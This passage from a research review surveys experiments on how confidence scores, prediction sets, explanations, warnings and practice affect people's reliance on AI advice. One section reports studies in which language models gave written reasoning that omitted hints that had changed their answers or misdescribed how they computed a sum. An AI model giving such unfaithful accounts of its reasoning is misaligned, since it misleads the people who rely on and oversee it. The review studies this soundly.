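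One remedy is an *ensemble*, in which developers train several models in different ways and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing data. Five models that give similar estimates for adults might give estimates anywhere from 20% to 90% for a baby. Bhatt and colleagues cite research in which ensembles of neural networks stayed calibrated after the data changed. Ensembles are among the methods that need the most computing power, because the developer has to train and run every model.

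### Prediction sets

A system can also express doubt by listing several possible answers. *Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing how many to list, so that the list (the *prediction set*) contains the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases. For a target of 90%, a simple version works like this:

1. The developer sets aside 99 cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
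2. She gives each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. The worse the model did, the higher the score.
3. She finds the 90th-lowest score, because 90 is 90% of 99 + 1. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new case, the system lists every answer that would score 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the model gives 55% to heartburn, 30% to angina, 10% to pneumonia and 5% to a pulled muscle. The set contains heartburn and angina. If the model had given heartburn 92%, the set would contain only heartburn. The set therefore shows a doctor how much doubt there is and which alternatives to consider.

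The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the third step corrects for that. But the new cases must come from the same source as the 99. The 90% is also only an average, so the sets can still miss the right answer much more often for infants than for adults.

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether conformal sets help people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues found that people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw sets of a fixed size with the same coverage. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues compared conformal sets with lists of a model's top answers. For easy images, the conformal sets were no better than the lists and sometimes worse. They helped more than the lists with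 images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. The coverage guarantee does not extend to such images, so the benefit probably came from seeing the alternatives in the set.

### Better-placed trust without better answers

Research on confidence displays usually starts from an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more. For each, they guessed, received information from an AI model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. They gained 5 cents for a right final answer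 and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these figures matched the model's real accuracy. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more low-confidence cases than a random sample would contain.

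Participants who did not see the scores chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw them chose it much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. This held even for participants who had to decide, without seeing the model's answer, whether to hand over the case. The scores therefore helped people adjust their trust case by case.

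However, their final answers were no more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. When its confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so being more willing to switch made a difference in few cases. When its confidence was low, people had good reason to doubt its answer, but their own was no better because the same cases were hard for them too.

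A simplified version with 100 cases has the same overall accuracies:

| | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 high-confidence cases | 45 | 40 |
| 50 low-confidence cases | 30 | 25 |

If the person follows the model when its confidence is high and uses her own judgment when it is low, she gets 45 + 25 = 70 cases right. She would get 75 right by ignoring the scores and always following the model. The scores would help if she were right in 35 of the low-confidence cases, because she would then get 80 right with the same policy.

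Being as accurate as the model on low-confidence cases is not enough for a person to improve on its answers. Suppose she and the model are each right in 30 of 50 such cases. If they are wrong on the same 20, she gains nothing by replacing its answers with hers. If they are wrong on different cases, she could improve the results, but she needs another clue about which of them is right, because the model's confidence is low in all 50.

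Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling participants they had done so. This made no difference to the results. The model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% without marital status, so knowing it gave participants little advantage. A doctor who has examined a patient may have much more useful information that a model lacks. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of eight groups, and could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

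### How a language model's wording affects confidence

Most people who use a chatbot see its text but not its token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information these users miss. In their two main experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short-answer trivia.

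The researchers calculated the expected calibration error of these estimates. They also calculated the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. They then did the same for the models' own probabilities.

| | Model's probabilities | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
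|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibration error (lower is better)* | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| *Discrimination (higher is better)* | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by believing the models too much. These models are several generations old, so the gap may differ in size for current ones.

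In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high certainty, at three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. People had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at spotting errors in them, with discrimination of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies.

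Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the probabilities warrant, though they tested neither. Developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. A model also writes its explanation after its answer, so the most likely continuation may be text that supports that answer.

The last column of the table shows the results when wording matched the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "I am not sure" at 65% or below, "I am sure" above 75%, and "I am somewhat sure" in between. People's estimates were better on both measures for all three models. But no participant used an assistant that always matched its wording to its probability. The researchers simulated one by keeping only the estimates from cases where the wording happened to fit. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results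 on the same data, which tends to exaggerate a benefit. Even averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's figures were 0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for discrimination, still better than with ordinary explanations.

As in the income experiment, better-placed confidence did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice tasks, people answered after seeing the model's answer and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to correct them.

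Hedged wording can help people answer more accurately. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the engine's replies included a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people agreed with the engine less often and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes.

### Marking the doubtful parts of a reply

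A single confidence figure for a long reply would not help a reader find one wrong date among twenty correct statements, so some developers mark individual words or phrases instead. In two experiments with 208 people, *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) compared several such designs. Participants preferred and trusted one that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and said it made the reply easier to check than plain text did. These results are participants' opinions of the display and don't show how many errors they caught.

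*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded what people did, and its results are less encouraging. Marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. When the display instead marked uncertainty in the relations within an answer, people followed fewer links and made fewer web searches, so the display partly replaced the checking it was meant to prompt. They also said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty marks, although they agreed with it no more often.

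In *More is not better* (2026), Ojewale and colleagues studied visual uncertainty cues in personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions, according to Benk and Sokol. The paper's subtitle refers to the "fragility of trust calibration".

Highlighting can also make people more cautious in general. In one task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people estimated a number, saw a language model's estimate and could then revise their own. Fewer of them adopted the model's exact figure when the display highlighted its uncertainty. But the experiment's interventions tended to reduce people's use of good advice as well as bad.

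In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that people who notice a doubtful passage still need help working out what is uncertain, judging whether it matters for their purpose, and deciding what to do about it. Their tool ranks the doubtful parts of a reply and links each to background information and possible responses.

### What a display needs in order to help

A confidence display can improve decisions if the confidence shown is accurate for the cases at hand, the person understands it, and it adds to what they already know.

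Even a simple label can be hard to interpret. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, showed people a map of images that a classifier had labelled "certain" or "uncertain". An uncertain image could be hard for the model to classify, or easy for an attacker to alter to fool the model. The label does not distinguish the two, although a user should look again at the first kind of image and may need to check where the second kind came from.

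People may also treat any sign of doubt as a fault. Arizona State University's *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) reports that people took uncertainty displayed on maps as a sign of unreliability rather than honesty. A nurse who reacted this way and rejected every output with a calibrated confidence of 70% would reject seven right ones for every three wrong ones. The form of the display matters too. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers, found that different framings of uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly.

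A nurse may learn nothing new from a confidence figure, even if it is accurate and she understands it. If a triage model's confidence falls only when vital signs are missing, and she already double-checks incomplete records, the display will not change what she does. The display would help if confidence also fell for some complete records that looked routine to her.

She doesn't have to know better than the model to benefit, provided she can find out more. Suppose a wrong output causes 20 units of harm, a further test costs 4, and the test always reveals the right answer. She should order the test when

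(1 − probability that the output is right) × 20 > 4

which means whenever that probability is below 80%. This is why calibration matters in practice. In the table of 1,000 cases, the model was right only 78% of the time when it stated 85%. A nurse who believed the 85% would skip the test for all 200 of those patients, although each of them should have had it.

Showing people a system's confidence can also distort the judgement they need to correct the system. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own answers followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was removed, and immediate feedback on people's answers only partly reduced it. If a doctor becomes more confident because a model reports high confidence, she loses some of her independent evidence that the model might be wrong.

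Constantly monitoring a confidence figure also takes effort. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes earlier research in which a system gave cues only when it detected that a person was trusting it too much or too little. These cues improved the team's performance. Such a system needs to estimate the person's ability as well as its own.

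## Experiments that show people an explanation

A confidence figure can warn a nurse that a triage tool may be wrong about a patient, but an explanation might give her something to check. If she learns that a low oxygen reading led to the recommendation, she can see whether the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. Most experiments have found that explanations do little to improve decisions, but a few have found large benefits. The differences between these experiments give some idea of when an explanation is worth showing.

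### Four kinds of explanation

People who are not AI experts usually see one of four kinds:

- *Feature weights* show how much each input pushed the output up or down. For text, the display usually highlights the most influential words.
- *Heatmaps* colour the parts of an image that most affected the output.
- *Examples* are past cases that resemble the present one, or altered versions of the present case that would have changed the answer.
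- *Written rationales* give reasons in ordinary language. Language models now write most of them.

Developers often produce weights and heatmaps by experimenting on a finished model from outside. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that solves visual puzzles. Their program blacked out a small square of the image, recorded how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed, then moved the square and repeated this until it had covered the whole image. The areas that changed the score most when blacked out got the strongest colours.

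As Durán and Jongsma pointed out, the person looking at the heatmap must decide whether to believe the explanation as well as the answer. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. A heatmap may not be faithful. Suppose a model reports pneumonia whenever it detects a shadow in either lung, and a patient has a shadow in both. Covering one shadow doesn't change the diagnosis, because the model still detects the other, so the heatmap marks neither shadow even though the two are the only reason for the diagnosis.

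### Does stated reasoning match what the model did?

Written rationales can be unfaithful too, and their fluency makes this harder to notice. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of its features estimated the rough size of the sum, while others computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in schools.

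In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the reasoning it wrote before answering 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current ones may differ.

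An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Anyone who follows the school method can confirm that 36 and 59 make 95, even though the model added them differently. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets a person verify the answer. Faithfulness matters more to a regulator who wants to know whether a model uses patients' sex, because a plausible rationale that leaves sex out would mislead her.

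### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people who had its help. In that case, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing new.

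Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

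On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation, the words behind the answer, were right 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

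Book reviews were a partial exception, since explanations improved accuracy on them by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors made participants less willing to follow its advice.

The study also tested a display that gave evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate. As with confidence scores, people could learn that an answer was doubtful without learning which answer was right.

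### A biased model in hospital cases

An explanation could also help by showing that a model uses the wrong evidence. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

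Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high probability of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
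| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This should have made the bias visible, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not reduce the harm. They estimated the benefit at 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have prevented more than half of the harm. Even with a benefit of 7.2 points, clinicians would have been less accurate than they were without AI.

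Heatmaps have also added little to good models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on such displays, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the last increase was not significant. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction but not how, so it may highlight the right place even when the model misclassifies a shadow in the lung.

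### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Language models can give reasons as well as locations. Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments on whether this helps, two with visual puzzles and one with LSAT logic questions. In each puzzle, people saw a grid of shapes with one panel missing and chose which of eight options completed the pattern.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. They could revise their answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

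The second experiment gave 100 people ten hard puzzles each. One group of 20 worked alone and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. The third experiment gave 80 people ten logic questions each, with four kinds of support. In both experiments the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six of the ten. A participant's accuracy is therefore

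0.6 × (share of right AI answers followed) + 0.4 × (error recovery)

where error recovery is the share of wrong AI answers that she replaced with the right one.

| Task and support | Right AI answers followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual puzzles* | | | |
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| *Logic questions* | | | |
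| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 30 errors, while people who read explanations corrected 13. But each group faced only 80 wrong answers. A test across all four kinds of support gave *p* = .055, just above the usual significance threshold of .05, and accuracy did not differ significantly among them. The two groups also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations, while a smaller network trained on such puzzles supplied the probabilities. The researchers also chose the ten puzzles separately for each group, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles or the models.

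Language-model explanations clearly raised accuracy on the logic questions. People who read them were right more often than every other group and more often than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether people who read the explanations also did better than people working alone. The evidence on how well people corrected the AI's mistakes is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for this as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error. Even with the best support, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

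An earlier version of the paper described a "persuasion paradox", in which written explanations increase people's confidence and their reliance on the AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. It also recommended that the AI decide cases where its probabilities clearly favoured one answer and that people decide the rest. The current version concludes that no single kind of support is best for every task. This fits the results better, since explanations gave the highest accuracy on the logic questions, and the poor recovery rate with explanations on the puzzles could be due to chance.

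The current conclusion may still attribute too much of the effect to the task. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5, which wrote the explanations for the logic questions, to comment on each of the four options, but they asked Claude to justify only the option it had chosen. A reader who sees comments on every option can compare them and may find a better answer among those the AI rejected. The researchers would have had to use both formats on both tasks to separate the effect of the task from that of the format.

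### More persuasive explanations

If explanations mainly persuade, more persuasive ones should have a greater effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people in 1994 census data earned more than a certain amount. All saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

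Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of these groups. People followed the AI more often when they read an explanation, but the increase was significant only for the neutral version. The mildly persuasive version came close to significance. The extreme version had a weaker effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. The extreme version also made people slower to answer.

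People relied more on both right and wrong predictions, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. That can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose an explanation leads someone to follow three more of an AI's right predictions and three more of its wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, she gains three right answers and loses three. Marusich and colleagues compared reliance on right and wrong predictions after seeing the main results, so this evidence is weaker than their finding on accuracy, which came from testing a prediction they had registered in advance.

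### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Nearly all of these written explanations went to people with no special knowledge of the task, and experts might be better at spotting a bad argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

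Radiologists who read the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning improved accuracy by helping radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors.

The study's figures only weakly support that claim. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the briefer output. Prompting GPT-4 to reason in steps also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning received better advice. When the researchers compared only cases where the model did equally well in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, but this excluded many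 cases where advice could make a difference.

The radiologists also did not seem to rely much on the quality of the reasoning. They accepted correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time when it was wrong. They may have already known the answer or not read the explanation closely.

The list of five diagnoses had a clearer, harmful effect. Radiologists who saw it accepted the model's first choice in at least 63% of the cases where that choice was wrong. Doctors routinely use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

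### The cost of checking

These results may be mixed because people check an explanation when it is worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a choice. A person can follow the AI, solve the problem alone or check the explanation, and she tends to pick whichever is most worth her time and effort.

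Suppose a right answer is worth 60 points to someone, effort subtracts points, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Following the AI earns her 0.8 × 60 = 48 points on average. If she always succeeds when she checks or solves, solving the problem herself earns 60 minus the points she loses by solving it. Checking the explanation earns 60 minus the points she loses by checking, minus a fifth of the points she would lose by solving, because one time in five she will find an error and have to solve the problem herself.

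| | Follow the AI | Solve alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem (solving costs 5, checking 2) | 48 | 55 | 57 |
| Hard problem (solving costs 30, checking 4) | 48 | 30 | 50 |
| Hard problem, awkward explanation (solving costs 30, checking 10) | 48 | 30 | 44 |

On the easy problem she has no reason to follow the AI blindly, so an explanation can't reduce her overreliance. On the hard problem she would follow it blindly without an explanation but will check a clear one. With the awkward explanation she goes back to following the AI, even though checking costs only a third as much as solving. So it is not enough for checking to be cheaper than solving. It is better than blind trust only when

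cost of checking < (share of AI answers that are wrong) × (value of a right answer − cost of solving)

For the hard problem, the limit is 0.2 × (60 − 30) = 6 points. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the limit would fall to 1.5 points, so people have less reason to check a more reliable AI.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. In some conditions it also drew a path there, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the exit. In the smallest mazes the path made no difference, and both results fit the account. The researchers had also predicted a benefit in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. In later studies,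 overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use, such as a drawn path instead of a list of directions like "left, up, right".

Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in earlier research. They compared 29 results from experiments with explanations to see whether people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed such a gain. Of the 24 where it did not, 21 showed no gain and three showed a gain that people also achieved without explanations.

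The kind of explanation an AI gives is a poor guide to whether people can use it to verify the answer. Suppose an AI explains its answers by highlighting text. If it states that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted encyclopedia, reading that sentence is enough to check the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to look for criticism in the rest of the review.

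An explanation that people can verify makes even a poor AI potentially useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person is right 80% of the time and the AI only 10%, but she can always tell when the AI is right. She accepts those answers and solves the rest herself, so she is right in 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 82% of cases.

The comparison of 29 results is less decisive than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the experiments were over, and they describe verification as a matter of degree, so other researchers might classify some cases differently. The mazes were also an unusually favourable test of their account, because every wrong path visibly crossed a wall, and few wrong diagnoses contain such an obvious mistake.

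### Does the account fit the newer results?

This account fits the experiment by Marusich and colleagues well. No explanation could prove that a particular student would pass, so checking could not help much. But the account doesn't predict that explanations would make people follow the AI more, unless we also assume, for example, that people take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of quality.

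It also fits the main result on logic questions. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check a comment on each option against the text, which is probably quicker than working out the whole argument. Expert explanations may have had a weaker effect because they made wrong answers harder to detect. Cohen and colleagues took them from Bansal and colleagues, who had written a plausible supporting argument for every wrong option.

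The visual puzzles are harder to interpret. In the earlier version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues suggested that readers must make an effort to translate a verbal description back into shapes and positions. If so, the explanations were hard to check, which would explain the poor result. But once someone has stated a rule such as "each row adds one dot", a reader can count the dots much faster than she could have found the rule. Supporters of the account could have pointed to this if explanations had helped on the puzzles. Nobody measured how long checking took, so the account fits either result.

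The hospital experiment is more of a problem for Fok and Weld's explanation. A clinician should need only seconds to notice that a heatmap highlights bone instead of lung, yet the heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from the model's errors. Fok and Weld could reply, correctly, that an irrelevant highlight discredits the model's reasoning without revealing the right diagnosis, so the clinician must still work that out alone. But clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time, so if they had recognised the bad reasoning and gone back to their own judgement, they should have regained most of the accuracy they lost. Either they didn't understand what the heatmap meant or they saw the problem and were influenced by the prediction anyway, and the effort of checking explains neither very well.

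Researchers could test this account fairly by first timing one group solving a set of problems and another group checking explanations for the same problems, then using those times to predict where explanations will reduce errors in a third group. The results would count strongly against the account if explanations helped just as much where checking took as long as solving, or if they didn't help where checking was quick, errors were common and a right answer was worth the effort.

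Fok and Weld propose a more specific test, which could also contradict their account. People see a maze with three exits and must say which is closest to the start. Fok and Weld predict that people who see the shortest path to each exit will outperform both the AI and people working alone. They predict that people who see only the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit will not, because the other two distances remain unknown. If the single path worked just as well, something other than verification would be helping.

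## Experiments with warnings, practice and incentives

A hospital can also try to improve how a nurse uses its triage tool without explaining the tool's answers. It can tell her how often the tool is wrong and for which patients, or let her practise on old cases and see the outcomes. It can make her choose a triage level before the recommendation appears, or reward her for being right. These methods can be used even with a completely opaque system, because they need only a record of its results or a change in how people work with it.

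### Stating accuracy and known limits

Telling people a system's overall accuracy should help those who follow it too often or too seldom, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. Warning them about a particular weakness can help with that. For example, a triage model that is right for 95% of 900 adults and 60% of 100 infants makes 45 errors on adults and 40 on infants. A nurse who knows about the weakness can double-check every infant's triage level, which covers 47% of the errors in a tenth of the patients.

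Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a statement of this kind with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated how much they trusted an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. With each image they saw a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a heatmap. Everyone first learned the system's overall accuracy. One group saw no example predictions, and three others saw, respectively, confident examples, unconfident examples, and one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

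People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples, with average ratings of about 73 out of 100 against 67. But they had also seen more of the system, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the same mix of examples without the warning. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the warning itself had any effect. The warning also gave people little to act on. A nurse can see that her patient is an infant, but nobody can tell by looking at a lesion whether a small distortion would have changed the system's assessment.

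### Practice with feedback

Ventura and colleagues expected people's trust to become better calibrated over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. This is unsurprising, because participants never learned the true diagnoses. They could notice that the two scores conflicted, but they couldn't tell that a prediction was wrong. The researchers also couldn't get reliable estimates from their statistical models of calibration over time. They cite earlier experiments in which the accuracy people observed often affected their trust more than the accuracy they had been told about, which suggests that practice needs feedback.

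Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave people that feedback. Their 240 participants used what appeared to be a single AI assistant for three tasks, with ten questions in each. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

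The researchers compared these estimates with a standard model of learning, which treats a starting belief as a number of imagined past cases. Suppose a person expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it get eight of ten cases right. Her estimate should rise to 9/11, or 82%, if the next answer is right and fall to 8/11, or 73%, if it is wrong. Biswas and colleagues worked out how firmly each participant held a belief by asking how one right or wrong answer would change it.

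Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the model implied. In the example, the person's estimate would move to about 81% or 76%. Feedback therefore improved estimates slowly, and after ten questions they still did not match the AI's real accuracy.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A participant who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another's started the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That may be too strict, because a company that builds a good travel planner may well build a good grammar checker, and participants could not have known that the accuracies were scripted. Carry-over still does harm when a system's abilities are uneven. People in the experiment handed over more questions when they believed the AI was more accurate,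 so a nurse who has found an assistant excellent at drafting letters may start asking it about drug doses with too much confidence.

In an experiment on planning university courses, 157 people dealt with a human adviser who sometimes overlooked an invalid course (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*). In some versions, an AI assistant caught the mistake. The mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser, but the correction did not raise their trust in the AI. Each person had only one session, so a longer record of corrections might have had more effect.

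### What ten successes show

Even someone who updates perfectly learns little about rare failures from a short period of practice. Suppose a nurse thinks it equally likely that a new tool makes a dangerous error in one case in 100 or in one case in 1,000. After *n* cases without such an error, the probability that she has the worse tool is

0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ)

| What she has seen | Probability that the tool fails in 1 case in 100 |
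|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| 10 successes | 48% |
| 100 successes | 29% |
| 300 successes | 6% |
| 10 successes, then one dangerous error | 90% |

Ten successes barely change her estimate because both tools would nearly always produce them. A single failure changes it far more. But ten successes are good evidence about common errors. If one tool were right half the time and the other 95% of the time, ten successes would reduce the probability that hers is the worse one from 50% to about 0.2%.

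Early successes can also mislead people when they come from unusually easy cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

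The radiologists trusted the AI too much, but they had some reason to. An AI that was wrong 30% of the time throughout would have only a 2.8% chance of getting its first ten cases right, so they could reasonably infer that this one was more accurate. But every radiologist saw the same run of successes, so the experiment can't show how much of the later harm those successes caused. The practical lesson for a hospital is to include cases the AI is known to have got wrong when staff practice with it. A nurse would learn more about a triage tool's weaknesses from ten old cases it got wrong than from ten ordinary ones, provided that someone also told her how rare such errors are.

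### Answering first, or waiting

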